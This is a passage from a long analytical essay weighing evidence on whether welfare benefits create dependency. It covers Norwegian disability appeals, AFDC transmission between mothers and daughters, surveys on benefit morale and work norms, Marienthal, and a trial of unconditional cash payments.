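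The Michigan families matter because they were long-term recipients, the group the Californian data revealed least about. About 4 in every 100 went to work after the sudden cut. Many more should have done so if most long-term recipients could support themselves and stayed on welfare because it was there.

But the result doesn't show why the others didn't. They may have been ill, or short of schooling and child care, before they claimed. Or their years on welfare may have left them without the skills and references they now needed. Withdrawing a benefit removes a reason not to work but doesn't repair that damage. So the Michigan result is strong evidence against the idea that people stay on welfare only because the money is there, but weak evidence about lost skills or confidence. Whichever explanation is right, removing the benefit by itself left the families poorer.

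### Mead's reply

A defender of Mead can say that income is the wrong measure, because Mead's purpose was to get recipients working and higher incomes would only be a welcome extra. By that standard, the reforms did better. Jobs First raised the share of women with earnings by about 7 percentage points, and the gain continued after the time limit had wiped out the increase in income. Bitler and colleagues quote a review of 20 randomised reform trials, which concluded that most of the programmes had neither raised nor lowered average income for most groups of recipients. Mead's side would count it as a success if people could work more without losing income, although those people would also have given up time at home.

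The Canadian trial also helps Mead's case. He had predicted that people who expect to fail will turn down even a good offer, and two-thirds of the parents didn't take up a supplement that, by the figures for the New Brunswick mother, made full-time work worth about six times as much as before. This doesn't prove him right, because many of these parents may have been unable to find 30 hours of work a week or someone to look after their children. But the low take-up does suggest that better pay alone won't move most long-term recipients into full-time work within a year.

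It is harder to show that the work requirement itself had an effect. Jobs First changed the treatment of earnings, the time limit and the work rules all at once, and officials seem to have rarely used its penalties. Enforcement can be studied more closely in Michigan, where families that broke the rules lost their benefits for about three months. A year later, 60 percent of them were still off welfare, and many of the mothers had found jobs. At best, they earned $500 to $800 more a quarter than before the penalty, less than the roughly $1,500 a family of three could get from welfare in that time. But the families had in effect selected themselves by not complying. Some mothers may have stopped attending appointments because they had already found a job, and others because their lives were in disorder.

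SSP Plus challenges Mead's view in another way. He doubted that poor people would keep working once supervision ended, yet the coached parents were earning more many years after the coaching stopped. They had volunteered for the trial, and the coaching was optional. Mead could answer that three years of close coaching is a kind of supervision, and that it may have taught habits that money alone did not. If so, the habits lasted without anyone to enforce them, which is more than he expected.

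Wilson feared that recipients would take jobs from people nearly as badly off. That question remains open, because a trial of this design can easily miss such displacement. If a mother under the new rules gets a job that would otherwise have gone to a mother in the control group, the first group has one more worker and the second has one fewer. The measured difference between the groups grows by two, though total employment hasn't changed. If the job would have gone to somebody outside the trial, that person doesn't appear in the data.

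## Whether parents' benefit receipt causes their children's

A trial that follows welfare recipients for a few years can't show what their children will do as adults. Yet much of the case against AFDC was about the children. Microeconomic Insights quotes the elder President Bush, who told Congress in 1992 that welfare "was never supposed to be passed from generation to generation like a legacy".

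Parents' benefit receipt is strongly correlated with their children's. In *Welfare Reform and the Intergenerational Transmission of Dependence*, Hartley, Lamarche and Ziliak (2021) used the Panel Study of Income Dynamics to follow American mothers and daughters. Among daughters who grew up before the welfare reforms of the 1990s, 59 percent of those whose mothers drew AFDC while the daughters were aged 12 to 18 went on to receive cash welfare, food stamps or SSI themselves between 19 and 27, compared with 19 percent of the other daughters.

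Poverty could produce a gap like this even if mothers had no influence on their daughters, just as lasting poor health can make one month on benefits seem to cause the next. Children also inherit some illnesses, go to schools near their parents' homes and often look for work in the same places.

Researchers have tried for decades to control for this shared background. The economists Levine and Zimmerman found in 1996 that family income and similar characteristics explained much of the link in AFDC receipt between generations, according to *Family Welfare Cultures* (Dahl, Kostøl and Mogstad, 2014). Other economists compared sisters, who share a family background, but sisters usually also share their mother's benefit history, which leaves little difference between them to study. In 2000 John Pepper showed that, without assumptions about who goes on welfare and why, researchers could learn almost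 nothing from the American data about whether mothers' receipt caused their daughters'.

### A lottery among Norwegian judges

Dahl and colleagues found that appeals for disability insurance in Norway go to judges almost at random. The insurance replaces part of the earnings of workers who can't do substantial work because of illness or injury. The social security office grants about three-quarters of claims straight away. Of the people it refuses, about a quarter appeal to a court in Oslo that handles cases for the whole country. Under the court's rules, department heads must assign cases "by the drawing of lots", and in practice the judges take turns. The judge reads the file and never meets the applicant.

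Some judges are much more lenient than others. Dahl and colleagues measured each judge's leniency by the share of appeals the judge allowed in all other cases, which was about 9 percent for fairly strict judges and about 22 percent for fairly lenient ones. Since applicants can't choose their judge, those who get a lenient one should be like those who get a strict one, as in a randomised trial. Dahl and colleagues checked 19 characteristics, including age, schooling, past earnings and diagnosis, and none reliably predicted how lenient an applicant's judge would be.

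They then studied 14,722 parent-child pairs in which the parent appealed between 1989 and 2005 and the child was already at least 18. They estimate that if 1,000 parents got a fairly lenient judge and another 1,000 got a fairly strict one, about 118 more parents would win in the lenient group. Five years later, about 7 more children in that group would be on disability insurance. The judge could affect the children only through the parent's case, so the extra wins must have led to the extra claims, at a rate of about 6 claims for every 100 wins.

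When a borderline applicant won, the chance that their adult child would be on disability insurance within five years rose by 6 percentage points (with a margin of error from about 2 to 10 points). After ten years, the effect was 12 points among the children whom Dahl and colleagues could follow that long. They calculate that only about 3 percent of these children would ever have gone on disability insurance during the study if their parents had lost, though in their summary for Microeconomic Insights they give the figure as 1 percent. By either figure, a parent's win made the child several times more likely to go on disability insurance.

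A simple comparison would have missed this effect, because children of parents who won were only about 1 point more likely to claim than children of parents who lost. Most of the losing parents had cases that no judge would have allowed, and their children were more likely to claim than the children of borderline applicants who lost. Selection usually makes welfare look more damaging than it is, but here it made the effect look smaller.

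A parent's win also lowered the child's chance of having a job five years after the appeal by 14 percentage points, in a group where 58 percent had one. The true fall could be anywhere from 1 to 26 points, but the estimate suggests that some of the children who claimed could have worked, and that the extra claims did not come only from sick people who would otherwise have gone without help.

These results apply to a narrow group. Dahl and colleagues estimate that the choice of judge could have changed the outcome for only about a quarter of the parent-child pairs. More than 70 percent of the children had a parent whom even the most lenient judge would have refused. The borderline parents more often had conditions that are hard to verify, such as back pain or mental illness. Three-quarters of the parents who lost their appeal applied again, and 65 percent of those eventually got the benefit.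 So the study compares children whose parents won on appeal with children whose parents lost, although about half of the parents who lost got the benefit later.

Borderline applicants matter for policy because they are the ones stricter rules would turn away. Dahl and colleagues simulated what would happen if judges became about 10 percent stricter. After ten years, the applicants' children accounted for almost half of the fall in the number of people on disability insurance.

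### What the children may have learned

All of these parents had applied and appealed, so their children had the same chance to learn how to fill in the forms. The benefit also could not have changed how the parents brought them up, because the children were already adults. The effect was at least as large among children who had already left home and among those aged 25 or over.

Normally, about a third of the children who applied reported the same broad type of disorder as their parent. Among those who applied because their parent had drawn a lenient judge, 63 percent did. It seems that seeing a parent succeed convinced some of them that a similar claim would work. If so, they were wrong about the reason, because the parent had won by being assigned a lenient judge. A parent's success may also have made claiming feel less shameful, and Dahl and colleagues can't separate this effect from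 the belief that a claim would succeed.

This resembles the way a first claim can make later ones easier, except that the parent's experience helps the child. It doesn't require anyone to lose the will to work. If the children's work norms had weakened generally, more of them should also have claimed Norway's ordinary welfare benefit. Dahl and colleagues found almost no change in such claims and took this as a sign that the children's attitudes had shifted only towards disability insurance. But their margin of error was about 11 points either way, so they could have missed a sizeable change.

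The result for neighbours is much more precise. Dahl and colleagues looked at more than 160,000 people who lived within four addresses of someone who appealed. When the appeal succeeded, the neighbours were no more likely to claim over the next five years, and the data rule out an increase of more than about 2 percentage points. This counts against the idea that people start claiming because they see a neighbour's claim succeed. It is weaker evidence about models in which norms erode as more people claim, because one successful appeal adds only one claimant to a street and the neighbours may never hear about it. The samples of siblings and spouses were too small to support a conclusion.

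### Mothers and daughters on AFDC

*Intergenerational Spillovers in Disability Insurance* (Dahl and Gielen, 2018), a study of the Netherlands, is also about disability insurance, which goes to people with a medical diagnosis and usually a record of work. The American argument, however, was about single mothers. They were not assigned to AFDC at random, so Hartley and colleagues instead used changes in what the states paid.

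Each state set its own maximum AFDC payment. When a state raised it, some poor mothers who would otherwise have managed without welfare had a reason to claim. Hartley and colleagues compared daughters by the maximum payment in their mother's state when the daughters were aged 12 to 18. They controlled for lasting differences between states, nationwide changes, and the payments available to the daughter as an adult. If higher payments drew more mothers onto AFDC, and their daughters then claimed more as adults, the mothers' claims would be the likely cause.

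By this method, a mother's time on AFDC made her daughter 27 percentage points more likely to be on the programme in a given year as an adult. People often don't report their benefits in surveys, and when Hartley and colleagues corrected for this in the daughters' answers, the effect rose to 43 points. A direct comparison of daughters, which adjusted for age, state and year but didn't use the changes in payments, gave less than 15 points. They think the estimate that uses the payments is higher because it reflects poor mothers whose decision to claim depended on how much the state paid.

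The method works only if a state's past payments affect a daughter's later claims solely by leading her mother to claim. But a higher payment also gives more money to mothers who would have been on AFDC anyway, which could change their daughters' lives. It may also lead neighbours to claim, so that the daughter grows up around more people on benefits. And a state that raises its payments may be changing its schools or health care at the same time. Hartley and colleagues got similar results when they allowed each state to follow its own trend, which accounts for gradual changes of this last kind but not sudden ones.

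Explanations of this sort are hard to dismiss because of their results for other outcomes. Using the same method, they estimate that a mother's time on AFDC made her daughter 55 percentage points more likely to stop at high school or earlier, and 72 points more likely to have a child as a teenager. For the second figure to be right, at least 72 percent of these girls must have become teenage mothers when their own mothers were on AFDC, and no more than 28 percent could have done so if their mothers had stayed off it. It's hard to believe that claiming alone had such a large effect. The estimates probably include the effect of something else about these families or the places they lived in, and the 27 points may be too high for the same reason.

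### What the 1996 reform broke, and what it left

States brought in their reforms at different times between 1992 and 1997, so Hartley and colleagues could also test whether the link between mothers and daughters weakened as each state changed its rules. It fell from 27 points to between 8 and 9. When they corrected for unreported benefits, it fell by about half. The link showed no sign of weakening in the years before a state's reform, and it dropped clearly soon after.

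Part of this is unsurprising, since people are less likely to inherit the habit of claiming a benefit that has become very hard to get. But Hartley and colleagues estimate that TANF use among daughters of former recipients fell by more than the programme's general decline would explain, and that the weaker link with their mothers' claiming accounts for at least half of the daughters' fall.

They then counted food stamps and SSI as well. Before the reform, a mother's time on AFDC made her daughter about 30 percentage points more likely to receive at least one of these benefits, and the effect was no smaller afterwards. Among daughters whose mothers had received cash welfare, the share who got only food stamps or SSI rose from 15 to 44 percent, and the share who got any of these benefits rose from 59 to 77 percent. Food stamp use grew among other families too, so the reform didn't cause all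 of this increase. The effect seemed to weaken among daughters of less-educated mothers, from 32 to 13 points, but that group had only 200 mother-daughter pairs after the reform, so the fall could easily be chance.

Hartley and colleagues found no change in how strongly a mother's time on welfare was associated with her daughter's low earnings, lack of work, limited schooling or early motherhood. If cash welfare had been holding these daughters back, reducing their reliance on it should have improved at least some of these outcomes. The results fit better with the view that families passed on their poverty and the daughters turned to whichever programme they could still get into.

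There is also some evidence that mothers pass on advice about welfare to their daughters. Some mothers with younger children still at home first went on welfare after an older daughter had left. Hartley and colleagues compared each of these daughters before and after her mother's first claim, so lasting traits of hers or her family's can't explain the change. Before the reform, the mother's claim made the daughter about 7 points more likely to claim. After the reform, it made her about 5 points less likely to. Mothers who had dealt with the new programme may have told their daughters that it wasn't worth the trouble. Ethnographers who talked to poor families heard of mothers who thought food stamps were still worth claiming.

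This knowledge isn't obviously bad for the daughter. Many people who qualify for benefits never claim them, and a daughter who knows the system may get through a bad year more easily. Hartley and colleagues say it isn't clear how strong the link between mothers and daughters ought to be.

### Years on welfare, daughters and sons

Critics of AFDC worried most about children who spent nearly their whole childhood on it. In a study revised in February 2026, Hartley and colleagues measured the share of childhood that each person's family had spent on AFDC or TANF. They included sons, whom earlier research had mostly ignored. The share of children in their sample who spent more than half of their childhood on cash welfare fell from about 17 percent before the reform to less than 10 percent after it.

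Hartley and colleagues rank children by the share of childhood they spent on welfare, then compare children at the same rank before and after the reform. Before the reform, a child seven-eighths of the way from the least time on welfare to the most had spent about 67 percent of her childhood on AFDC. After it, a child at the same rank had spent about 40 percent on TANF. They treat the two as the same kind of child and attribute the 27-percentage-point difference in exposure to the change in rules.

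Life also changed in other ways between the two generations. To allow for this, Hartley and colleagues used children who had spent less than about a quarter of their childhood on welfare as a comparison group. The reform had hardly affected how long these children's families claimed, so any change in how they fared as adults must have had other causes. The researchers subtracted this change from the change among children who had spent longer on welfare, and attributed the rest to the time on welfare.

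This method works only if children at the same rank before and after the reform come from similar families, and if the other changes affected lightly and heavily exposed children alike. Hartley and colleagues tested the first condition and found no evidence against it. The second is harder to accept. They observed the first generation as adults between 1986 and 1992 and the second between 2008 and 2018, during and after a severe recession. People who had grown up very poor may well have suffered more from the recession than people whose families had claimed for a year or two.

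The effect of childhood welfare on later benefit use varied with how much people used benefits as adults. Among those who used them little, each extra percentage point of childhood spent on welfare added about one point to the share of their early adult years on cash welfare, food stamps or SSI. Among those in the middle of the range, it added nothing for daughters and 0.6 points for sons. Among the heaviest users, it reduced that share by 0.6 points for daughters and 0.4 for sons. The reduction for the heaviest-using sons could be due to chance, as could the average effect for all daughters, according to the margins of error in Hartley and colleagues' January 2025 version.

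This does not fit the story of inherited dependency. If long years on welfare taught children to live on it, the effect should be largest among the people who depend on benefits most, but the 2025 estimates show the biggest reduction among heavy-using daughters who had spent three-quarters or more of their childhood on welfare. The money may have helped the most deprived children, and losing it may have left them needing more help later. The expansion of food stamps and SSI between the two generations could also explain this pattern, if it mostly reached people from the poorest homes.

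The earnings results are more favourable to the critics. For daughters with low earnings, each extra percentage point of childhood on welfare lowered their earnings by 1 to 2 percent of the poverty line. Two more years out of eighteen would lower a daughter's yearly earnings by 11 to 22 percent of the poverty line. Most of the loss came from working fewer hours. For sons, Hartley and colleagues found no significant loss at any level of earnings. In the 2025 version they had reported a modest loss of hourly wages for both sexes, but in the revision they find none for sons and only weak signs of one for daughters.

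Sons and daughters grew up in similar homes and saw their mothers claim welfare for about as long. If living on welfare had weakened children's character in general, the sons should have suffered too. But cash welfare went almost entirely to single mothers, so only girls could expect to qualify for it one day. Hartley and colleagues suggest that this expectation may explain the difference. A daughter who expected to be able to claim had less reason to prepare for a career, much as Murray would have predicted. Time limits should have weakened that expectation. Girls may also have followed their mothers' example more than boys did.

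### When support in childhood helps

Benefits also help feed children, and this can matter more to them than anything they learn about claiming. Anna Aizer and her colleagues studied mothers' pensions, the cash aid that preceded AFDC. Hilary Hoynes and Martha Bailey, each with colleagues, studied children whose families gained access to food stamps as the programme spread across the country. In all these studies, support in childhood made people more self-sufficient as adults, the opposite of what a dependency trap between generations would do.

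These findings are compatible with the Norwegian ones. The Norwegian children were already adults, so their parents' benefit could no longer improve their diet or early schooling and influenced them mostly by example. Food stamps reached some children when they were very young, and gave their families more to spend on food. A girl could grow up healthier because of food stamps, earn more as a result, and still know from her mother how to claim benefits if she lost her job. A researcher who looked at her earnings would conclude that the programme had made her more independent, while one who looked at her claims might conclude the opposite.

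The studies also measure different things. Hartley and colleagues point out that most research on access to aid in childhood compares families who could claim with families who couldn't, whether or not they claimed. This spreads the effect over families who never claimed, so it will usually understate what the aid did for those who received it. It also avoids much of the selection bias, because a family doesn't choose when a programme arrives in its area.

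The findings on mothers' pensions are harder to reconcile with those on AFDC, since both programmes gave cash to poor mothers. The likeliest explanation is that the families differed in what they would have lived on otherwise. A widow in the 1920s might have had almost nothing without her pension. The AFDC estimates rest mainly on mothers who claimed because their state had raised its payments, which suggests that they could have got by without welfare, perhaps by working. The benefit would then have added less to the family's income and replaced more of the mother's work. This is a guess, but it fits both sets of results, and it would mean that aid most helps children whose families would have the least without it.

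Supporters of work requirements draw a different lesson. *It's Not Surprising That No-Strings-Attached Cash Didn't Help Kids*, a commentary from AEI, a free-market think tank, argues that the Earned Income Tax Credit has the strongest record of helping children develop because parents must work to get it. It describes the evidence for aid without work as either weaker or more than fifty years old, from a time when poor families had far less. The age of the evidence is a fair concern, since results from the first years of food stamps may not carry over to children who already have enough to eat. But the tax credit both gives families money and draws mothers into work, so its success doesn't show which of the two helped the children.

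Denmark recently cut benefits and added work requirements at the same time. In *Welfare Reform*, Simonsen, Skipper and Smith (2025) compared families who were on welfare when the government announced the change with families who had been on it exactly a year earlier. Mothers claimed somewhat less and worked slightly more. The children did no worse at school in the short run, but they reported slightly lower well-being there, and reports to child protection services rose substantially. So the mothers' extra work did not make up for the lost income, at least in the first years. The children are still too young to show whether they will claim less as adults.

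To separate the effect of the money from the effect of the parents' example, researchers would need to give randomly chosen families more income without changing what their children see of the welfare office. The negative income tax trials of the 1970s came closer to this than any of the comparisons above, though they lasted only a few years.

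## Whether work norms weaken where benefits are generous

Benefit records can show that a daughter went on welfare as her mother had, but not what she thought about it. She may have been ashamed, or she may never have thought of it as shameful. Critics of welfare fear that generous benefits make the second attitude more common. This can also happen in the norm models of Lindbeck and his colleagues, perhaps a generation later.

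To learn whether generous benefits weaken work norms, researchers have to ask people what they believe. Some have asked whether it is ever right to cheat the benefit office, and the answers have mostly favored critics of generous benefits. Others have asked whether people would want a job even if they didn't need the money, and those answers have mostly favored the critics' opponents.

### Is it ever right to cheat?

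The World Values Survey asks representative samples of people in more than 80 countries whether "claiming government benefits to which you are not entitled" can be justified, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Economists call the reluctance to cheat "benefit morale". *Is the Welfare State Self-destructive?* (Heinemann, 2007) was the first paper to use these answers to test Lindbeck's theory. Heinemann found lower benefit morale where benefits and unemployment had grown more over the previous twenty years.

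Halla, Lackner and Schneider (2009), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Dynamics of the Welfare State*, repeated the analysis with Heinemann's data. They were concerned that comparisons between countries could mislead, because countries differ in many ways unrelated to benefits. On a reversed scale, where 10 means that cheating is never justifiable, Danes average 9.62 and Greeks 7.22. If benefits happened to grow faster in countries like Greece, benefit growth would seem to lower morale even if it had no effect. When Halla and colleagues compared each country only with itself at other dates, Heinemann's result disappeared.

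Halla and colleagues then tested the theory on survey answers from 30,582 people in 18 mostly rich countries between 1990 and 2000. Because norms should, in theory, change slowly, they looked at public social spending and unemployment in the year of each survey, five years earlier and ten years earlier. Extra spending worth 1 percent of GDP went with a rise in benefit morale of about 0.03 points in the same year, but a fall of 0.22 points ten years later. An extra percentage point of unemployment went with a rise of 0.06 points in the same year and a fall of 0.09 points ten years later. They concluded that the welfare state destroys its own economic foundation.

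Average social spending in these countries rose from 17.3 percent of GDP in 1980 to 21.5 percent in 2003. By their estimate, a rise of that size would lower benefit morale by about 0.9 points ten years later, more than twice the gap in benefit morale between the richest and poorest households.

The decline appears only after Halla and colleagues adjust for other influences, including a general rise in morale over the decade. In the raw data, the average moved by less than a quarter of a point in each of the seven countries surveyed both in 1990 and in 1999 or 2000, and it rose in three of them.

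The estimate also rests on very few surveys. Nine of the 18 countries appear only once, so they provide no evidence about change over time. The other nine supply 22 surveys, which give 13 changes from one survey to the next. From these, Halla and colleagues estimate six effects of spending and unemployment, while also controlling for national income, prices and the survey period. With so little data, one unusual survey could change the results a lot. Spain's average fell from 9.10 in 1995 to 8.47 in 1999, then rose to 8.94 in 2000. A norm that takes a generation to erode shouldn't fall and largely recover within five years, so at least part of the movement is probably noise. Halla and colleagues acknowledge that they need more survey waves.

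Their measure of generosity also includes old-age pensions and health care, so a country with an ageing population can look more generous without paying its unemployed any more than before.

Some critics cite a simpler measure, the share of people who say that cheating on benefits is never justifiable. A commentary from FEE, an American free-market foundation, reports that this share fell in Sweden from 82 percent in the early 1980s to 61 percent in 2005–2008, and in Norway from 80 to 56 percent. These falls are large and span a longer period, so they are harder to dismiss as noise. But they don't show how much people's views changed, because someone who moves from "never" to the next point on the scale counts the same as someone who now sees nothing wrong with fraud. Without a comparison country, they also don't show that benefits caused the change.

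Unemployment is one rival explanation. Heinemann (2009) argues that a deep economic crisis can itself erode norms, and finds that a sharp rise in unemployment lowers people's disapproval of both tax evasion and benefit fraud. Sweden had a severe recession in the early 1990s, between the two surveys. If economic crises make people more forgiving of cheating in general, generous benefits may explain little of the change.

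Most long-term recipients are also entitled to what they receive, so we learn little about them from a question about fraud. Someone can live on lawful benefits for twenty years and still think that people who cheat should go to prison. People don't always act on the standards they give to interviewers, either. Swedes in Halla and colleagues' sample averaged 8.98 out of 10, yet a Swedish study they cite found that many more men reported sick during popular televised sporting events.

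### Younger Swedes claim more

Ljunge (2011), in *Increasing Demands on the Welfare State?*, looked at what Swedes did as well as what they said. Take-up of social insurance, which includes sick pay, rose by almost one percentage point with each successive birth cohort, and the trend held across demographic groups. The programme rules had stayed the same for decades, so more generous benefits can't explain the rise.

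The example of older people may partly explain why younger generations have a higher demand for benefits. Ljunge (2012), in *The Spirit of the Welfare State?*, assumed that people find claiming more attractive the more older generations have claimed before them. This effect could account for half of the younger generations' higher demand. An earlier draft, *Sick of the Welfare State?* (2010), put the share at three-quarters, which suggests that the figure depends a good deal on how the model is built.

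Old and young people might also make similar claims because something else affects both, such as a bad local employer. To deal with this, Ljunge used death rates among the older generations to predict how much they had claimed. Death rates reflect older people's health, which affects how much they claim. He assumes that their health affects younger people's claims only through the example older people set by claiming. With this method, the influence of older people's behaviour looked even stronger. The assumption fails, though, if whatever made the older people ill also made the younger ones ill.

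Younger Swedes could have copied their elders without losing any belief in work. They may have learned from them what the system covers and how to claim it, as the daughters of American welfare mothers seem to have done. The unexplained half could come from more stressful jobs, doctors who sign people off work more readily, or a greater willingness to admit to depression.

Ljunge also reports that younger generations in many countries are more relaxed about claiming benefits, but Halla and colleagues found no such difference. They disagree partly because a person's age and year of birth always add up to the year of the survey, which makes the effects of the three hard to separate. If a thirty-year-old in 2000 is more forgiving of benefit fraud than a sixty-year-old, she may belong to a laxer generation, or she may become stricter as she gets older. Comparing her with thirty-year-olds in 1970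 removes the difference in age but mixes up the effect of her generation with everything else that changed between 1970 and 2000.

Separating the three effects requires an extra assumption, however much data is available. Halla and colleagues treated people born within the same five years as one generation, and found that the differences between generations disappeared while each year of age added about 0.03 points to benefit morale. On this interpretation, young people have always been somewhat laxer, and most become stricter as they age. Ljunge's figures on claims are harder to explain by age, because older people usually have worse health and should need sick pay more.

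### Would people work if they didn't need the money?

In 2010 the European Social Survey asked people whether they would enjoy having a paid job even if they didn't need the money. *The bigger the worse?* (van der Wel and Halvorsen, 2015) compared the answers of about 19,000 people in 18 countries with each country's benefit spending. It measured generosity as spending on unemployment, sickness, disability, housing, social exclusion and families, excluding old-age pensions, divided by the share of working-age people without a job. Dividing by that share keeps a country from looking generous merely because many people there are out of work.

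People in countries with more generous benefits were more likely to want a job. According to the British Sociological Association's *Generous welfare benefits make people more likely to want to work* (2015), almost 80 percent of people said they wanted one in Norway, which paid the highest benefits of the 18 countries. Britain was average both in its benefits and in the share who wanted a job, at almost 60 percent. The share was about 40 percent in Estonia, one of the least generous countries, and Newsweek gives 23 percent for the Czech Republic. It was also higher in countries that spent more on helping unemployed people into work.

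This is the opposite of what the critics would expect, and other research points the same way. The Swedish sociologist Ingrid Esser studied attitudes to work across welfare systems in her thesis, *Why Work?* She found that extensive welfare systems do not make people lazy, according to the Swedish newspaper Flamman.

Van der Wel and Halvorsen's result has the same weakness as Heinemann's. They compared different countries in a single year, so they couldn't compare any country with itself over time. Norway is much richer than Estonia, and its jobs are probably better paid, safer and more pleasant. A Norwegian who says she would enjoy a job may have a very different job in mind than an Estonian does. Estonia was also just coming out of a deep recession in 2010.

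Strong work norms could also be a cause of generous benefits. Halla and colleagues discuss work by the economists Yann Algan and Pierre Cahuc, who argue that governments can afford generous unemployment benefits only where few people abuse them, and that where trust is low, governments instead protect workers by making them hard to fire. If so, generous countries had strong norms before they had generous benefits. That would explain why Denmark can combine high benefits with high benefit morale, but it doesn't show whether the benefits will weaken the norm over time.

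Van der Wel and Halvorsen suggest that generous benefits might make people want to work more. More people have jobs in the generous countries, so more have good experiences of work, and those who have received help may want to give something back. They also looked at groups with weaker ties to the labour market, who should be most tempted by benefits. These groups also wanted work more in generous countries, but in some of them the link between generosity and wanting to work was weaker than among other people. This gives the critics some support, although the link was still positive.

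The two surveys' results can differ because the benefit-morale question measures whether people think it is wrong to take benefits they aren't entitled to, while the job question measures whether they would enjoy working. Someone can hate his job and still think it disgraceful to live off the state, or love his work and see nothing wrong with claiming a little extra. In Norway, only 56 percent of people thought in 2005–2008 that benefit fraud was never justifiable, yet almost 80 percent said in 2010 that they would enjoy having a job even if they didn't need the money. If both figures are right, Norwegians have become more tolerant of benefit fraud but still want to work themselves.

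German data come closer than either question to capturing the duty to support oneself that Lindbeck's models describe. Using surveys that follow the same people over time, the economist Chadi found that living off public money makes people significantly less happy. This included people whose low pay was topped up by benefits, though they seemed much better off than people with no job. It's hard to see why public money would make people unhappy if they felt no duty to support themselves. But this shows only that many Germans still felt the norm, which could have been stronger in their grandparents' time.

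People can also worry about other people's motivation while thinking well of their own. *Popular perceptions of welfare state consequences* (2012) used a 2008 survey that asked people in 25 European countries how they thought welfare affected society. They saw its social benefits more clearly than its economic and moral costs. In more developed welfare states, people perceived both the good and the bad effects more strongly. So the belief that benefits do moral harm is more common in the countries that pay more, and people's own wish to work is also stronger there by van der Wel and Halvorsen's measure. Either people in those countries have seen harm that the job question doesn't measure, or they have just heard more arguments about it.

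### Any job, or a decent one?

Much of the British argument about unemployed people's motivation is about what counts as wanting work. Since 2012, claimants in Britain have risked losing money if they refuse to apply for a job an official picks for them. Dunn and Saunders, in *Unemployed people's attitudes regarding labour market choices and welfare conditionality*, compared three large interview studies of the new rules. In all three, most unemployed people accepted that they had a duty to look for work in return for benefits.

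Two of the studies, by academics, concluded that claimants were already strongly committed to working, so the threats were unnecessary. In the third, for the government department that runs the benefits, some claimants thought any job was better than none, while others preferred to work only if the job left them better off, counting enjoyment and prospects as well as money. Threats made little difference to the first group, but the second group searched harder and some of its members took jobs they would previously have ruled out.

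Dunn and Saunders think the academics had met the same two groups. One of the academic reports listed "the unsuitability of low wage and insecure work" among the barriers that kept keen jobseekers out of work. Whether that is a barrier or an excuse depends on whether one thinks people should have to take bad jobs, and Mead and Wilson never agreed on that.

Dunn and Saunders then used British survey data to study who would turn down an unattractive job. People who said they would rather be jobless than take or keep a job with some drawback were significantly more likely to be unemployed, even after adjusting for other differences. This is evidence against the claim that unemployed people have the same attitudes to work as everyone else, but it doesn't show that benefits caused the difference. Picky people may lose jobs more often and find new ones more slowly, or people may become pickier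 after a series of bad jobs. Someone can also want very much to work and still refuse to clean toilets, and the survey of 18 countries measured only the wish to work.

### Three generations who never worked

British politicians have often spoken of families in which three generations have never worked. In a study published in 2012, the sociologist Tracy Shildrick and her colleagues looked for such families in very poor neighbourhoods of Glasgow and Middlesbrough where unemployment had been high for decades. They recruited through local organisations and in the neighbourhoods themselves. They found none, so they relaxed their criteria and interviewed 20 families in which a parent had been out of work for years and a grown-up child was also unemployed.

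The parents had usually worked at some time, but had since run into several problems at once, especially ill health. They wanted their children to have jobs and not to live as they had. The children said they had seen what long unemployment was like at home and hoped to avoid it.

Shildrick and her colleagues looked where such families should have been most common, so their search makes it very unlikely that there are many. It can't prove that there are none, and families with something to hide may have stayed away. The search was also for an extreme case, three generations with no work at all, and parents could pass on a weaker attachment to work without it. Interviews show what parents hoped for better than what their children learned from watching them, and most parents would tell a researcher that they wanted their children to work, whatever happened at home. Still, if living on benefits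 had become an accepted way of life, some parents should have defended it.

These families sound more demoralised by their circumstances than comfortable in them, and researchers had described something similar eighty years earlier. The Austrian village of Marienthal depended on a textile factory that shut down in 1929 and 1930, leaving most families on unemployment relief. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel led a study there in the early 1930s and found that people did less after the closure, though the researchers had expected them to use their free time. People borrowed fewer books from the workers' library, even though it had stopped charging, and men took longer to walk down the street because they had nowhere to be.

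The researchers blamed this on the loss of work, though it looks a lot like psychological dependency and everyone affected was living on public money. A job had given people a timetable, company and a reason to hurry, and relief replaced only part of the wage. The most apathetic families also tended to have the lowest incomes. If relief itself had caused the apathy, families receiving more of it should have been more apathetic. But relief shrank and eventually ran out, so the poorest families had often been unemployed the longest, which could also explain their apathy. The rules on relief may have made matters worse too, because people could lose it for taking odd jobs. One man reportedly lost his for earning a little by playing the harmonica.

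The Marienthal study can't separate the effects of unemployment from those of relief, because the two began together. That would have required a comparison with a similar village that lost its factory and got no relief, and it is hard to believe that people there would have been more energetic. The study shows that apathy among people on benefits is poor evidence that benefits caused it.

### When the money came by lottery

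Random assignment avoids many of these problems. In a recent American trial, the non-profit research group OpenResearch randomly chose 1,000 people on low incomes to receive $1,000 a month for three years with no conditions, and 2,000 others to receive $50 a month. If money without work weakens the work norm, the first group should have ended up valuing work less than the second.

In their plan, *The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers*, the researchers settled in advance on four statements from the World Values Survey for people to agree or disagree with: work is a duty towards society, people who don't work turn lazy, people need a job to develop their talents fully, and nobody should have to work if they don't want to. These are much closer to the work norm than a question about fraud.

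OpenResearch's *Key Findings* (2024) reports that the cash raised the combined score by 2 percent. Recipients also became more likely to support work requirements for Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes. Yet they worked slightly less than the control group.

The rise is small, and *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* reports only "some evidence" that recipients saw work as more important. The researchers measured dozens of attitudes, so one or two were likely to change by chance. Most of the others, including political preferences and trust in government, did not change. The result is too weak to conclude that free money makes people value work more, but it is more useful as evidence that it doesn't make them value work less, at least over three years.

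Interviews suggest how the cash might have strengthened the belief. Some recipients who started without a job used the money to pay for training, or to get by while they looked for work they wanted. One of them, whom OpenResearch calls Kenzie, was living with her husband and four children in her parents' house and felt "like a little bit of a failure". She took a course, qualified to sell insurance and found a job. By the end she credited her own effort as well as the money, and thought her former husband would have wasted the money. Others also contrasted themselves with people who would use the cash "the wrong way".

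This can't be the whole explanation, because recipients as a group worked less. Those who cut back must have outnumbered or outweighed those who moved into jobs. Perhaps some of the people who cut back said work was important because they felt uneasy about getting money they hadn't earned. If so, the score rose because they still felt bound by the norm.

The trial has limits that matter particularly for norms. According to the study plan, it can't test effects on cultural attitudes to work because recipients were scattered across two states. Recipients also knew that the payments would stop after three years. The money was a gift from non-profit organisations, so nobody had to become a "welfare mother" to get it. The trial excluded people who received disability benefits or lived in subsidised housing, because they might have lost that support by taking part. Some of them would have relied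 on support for longest.

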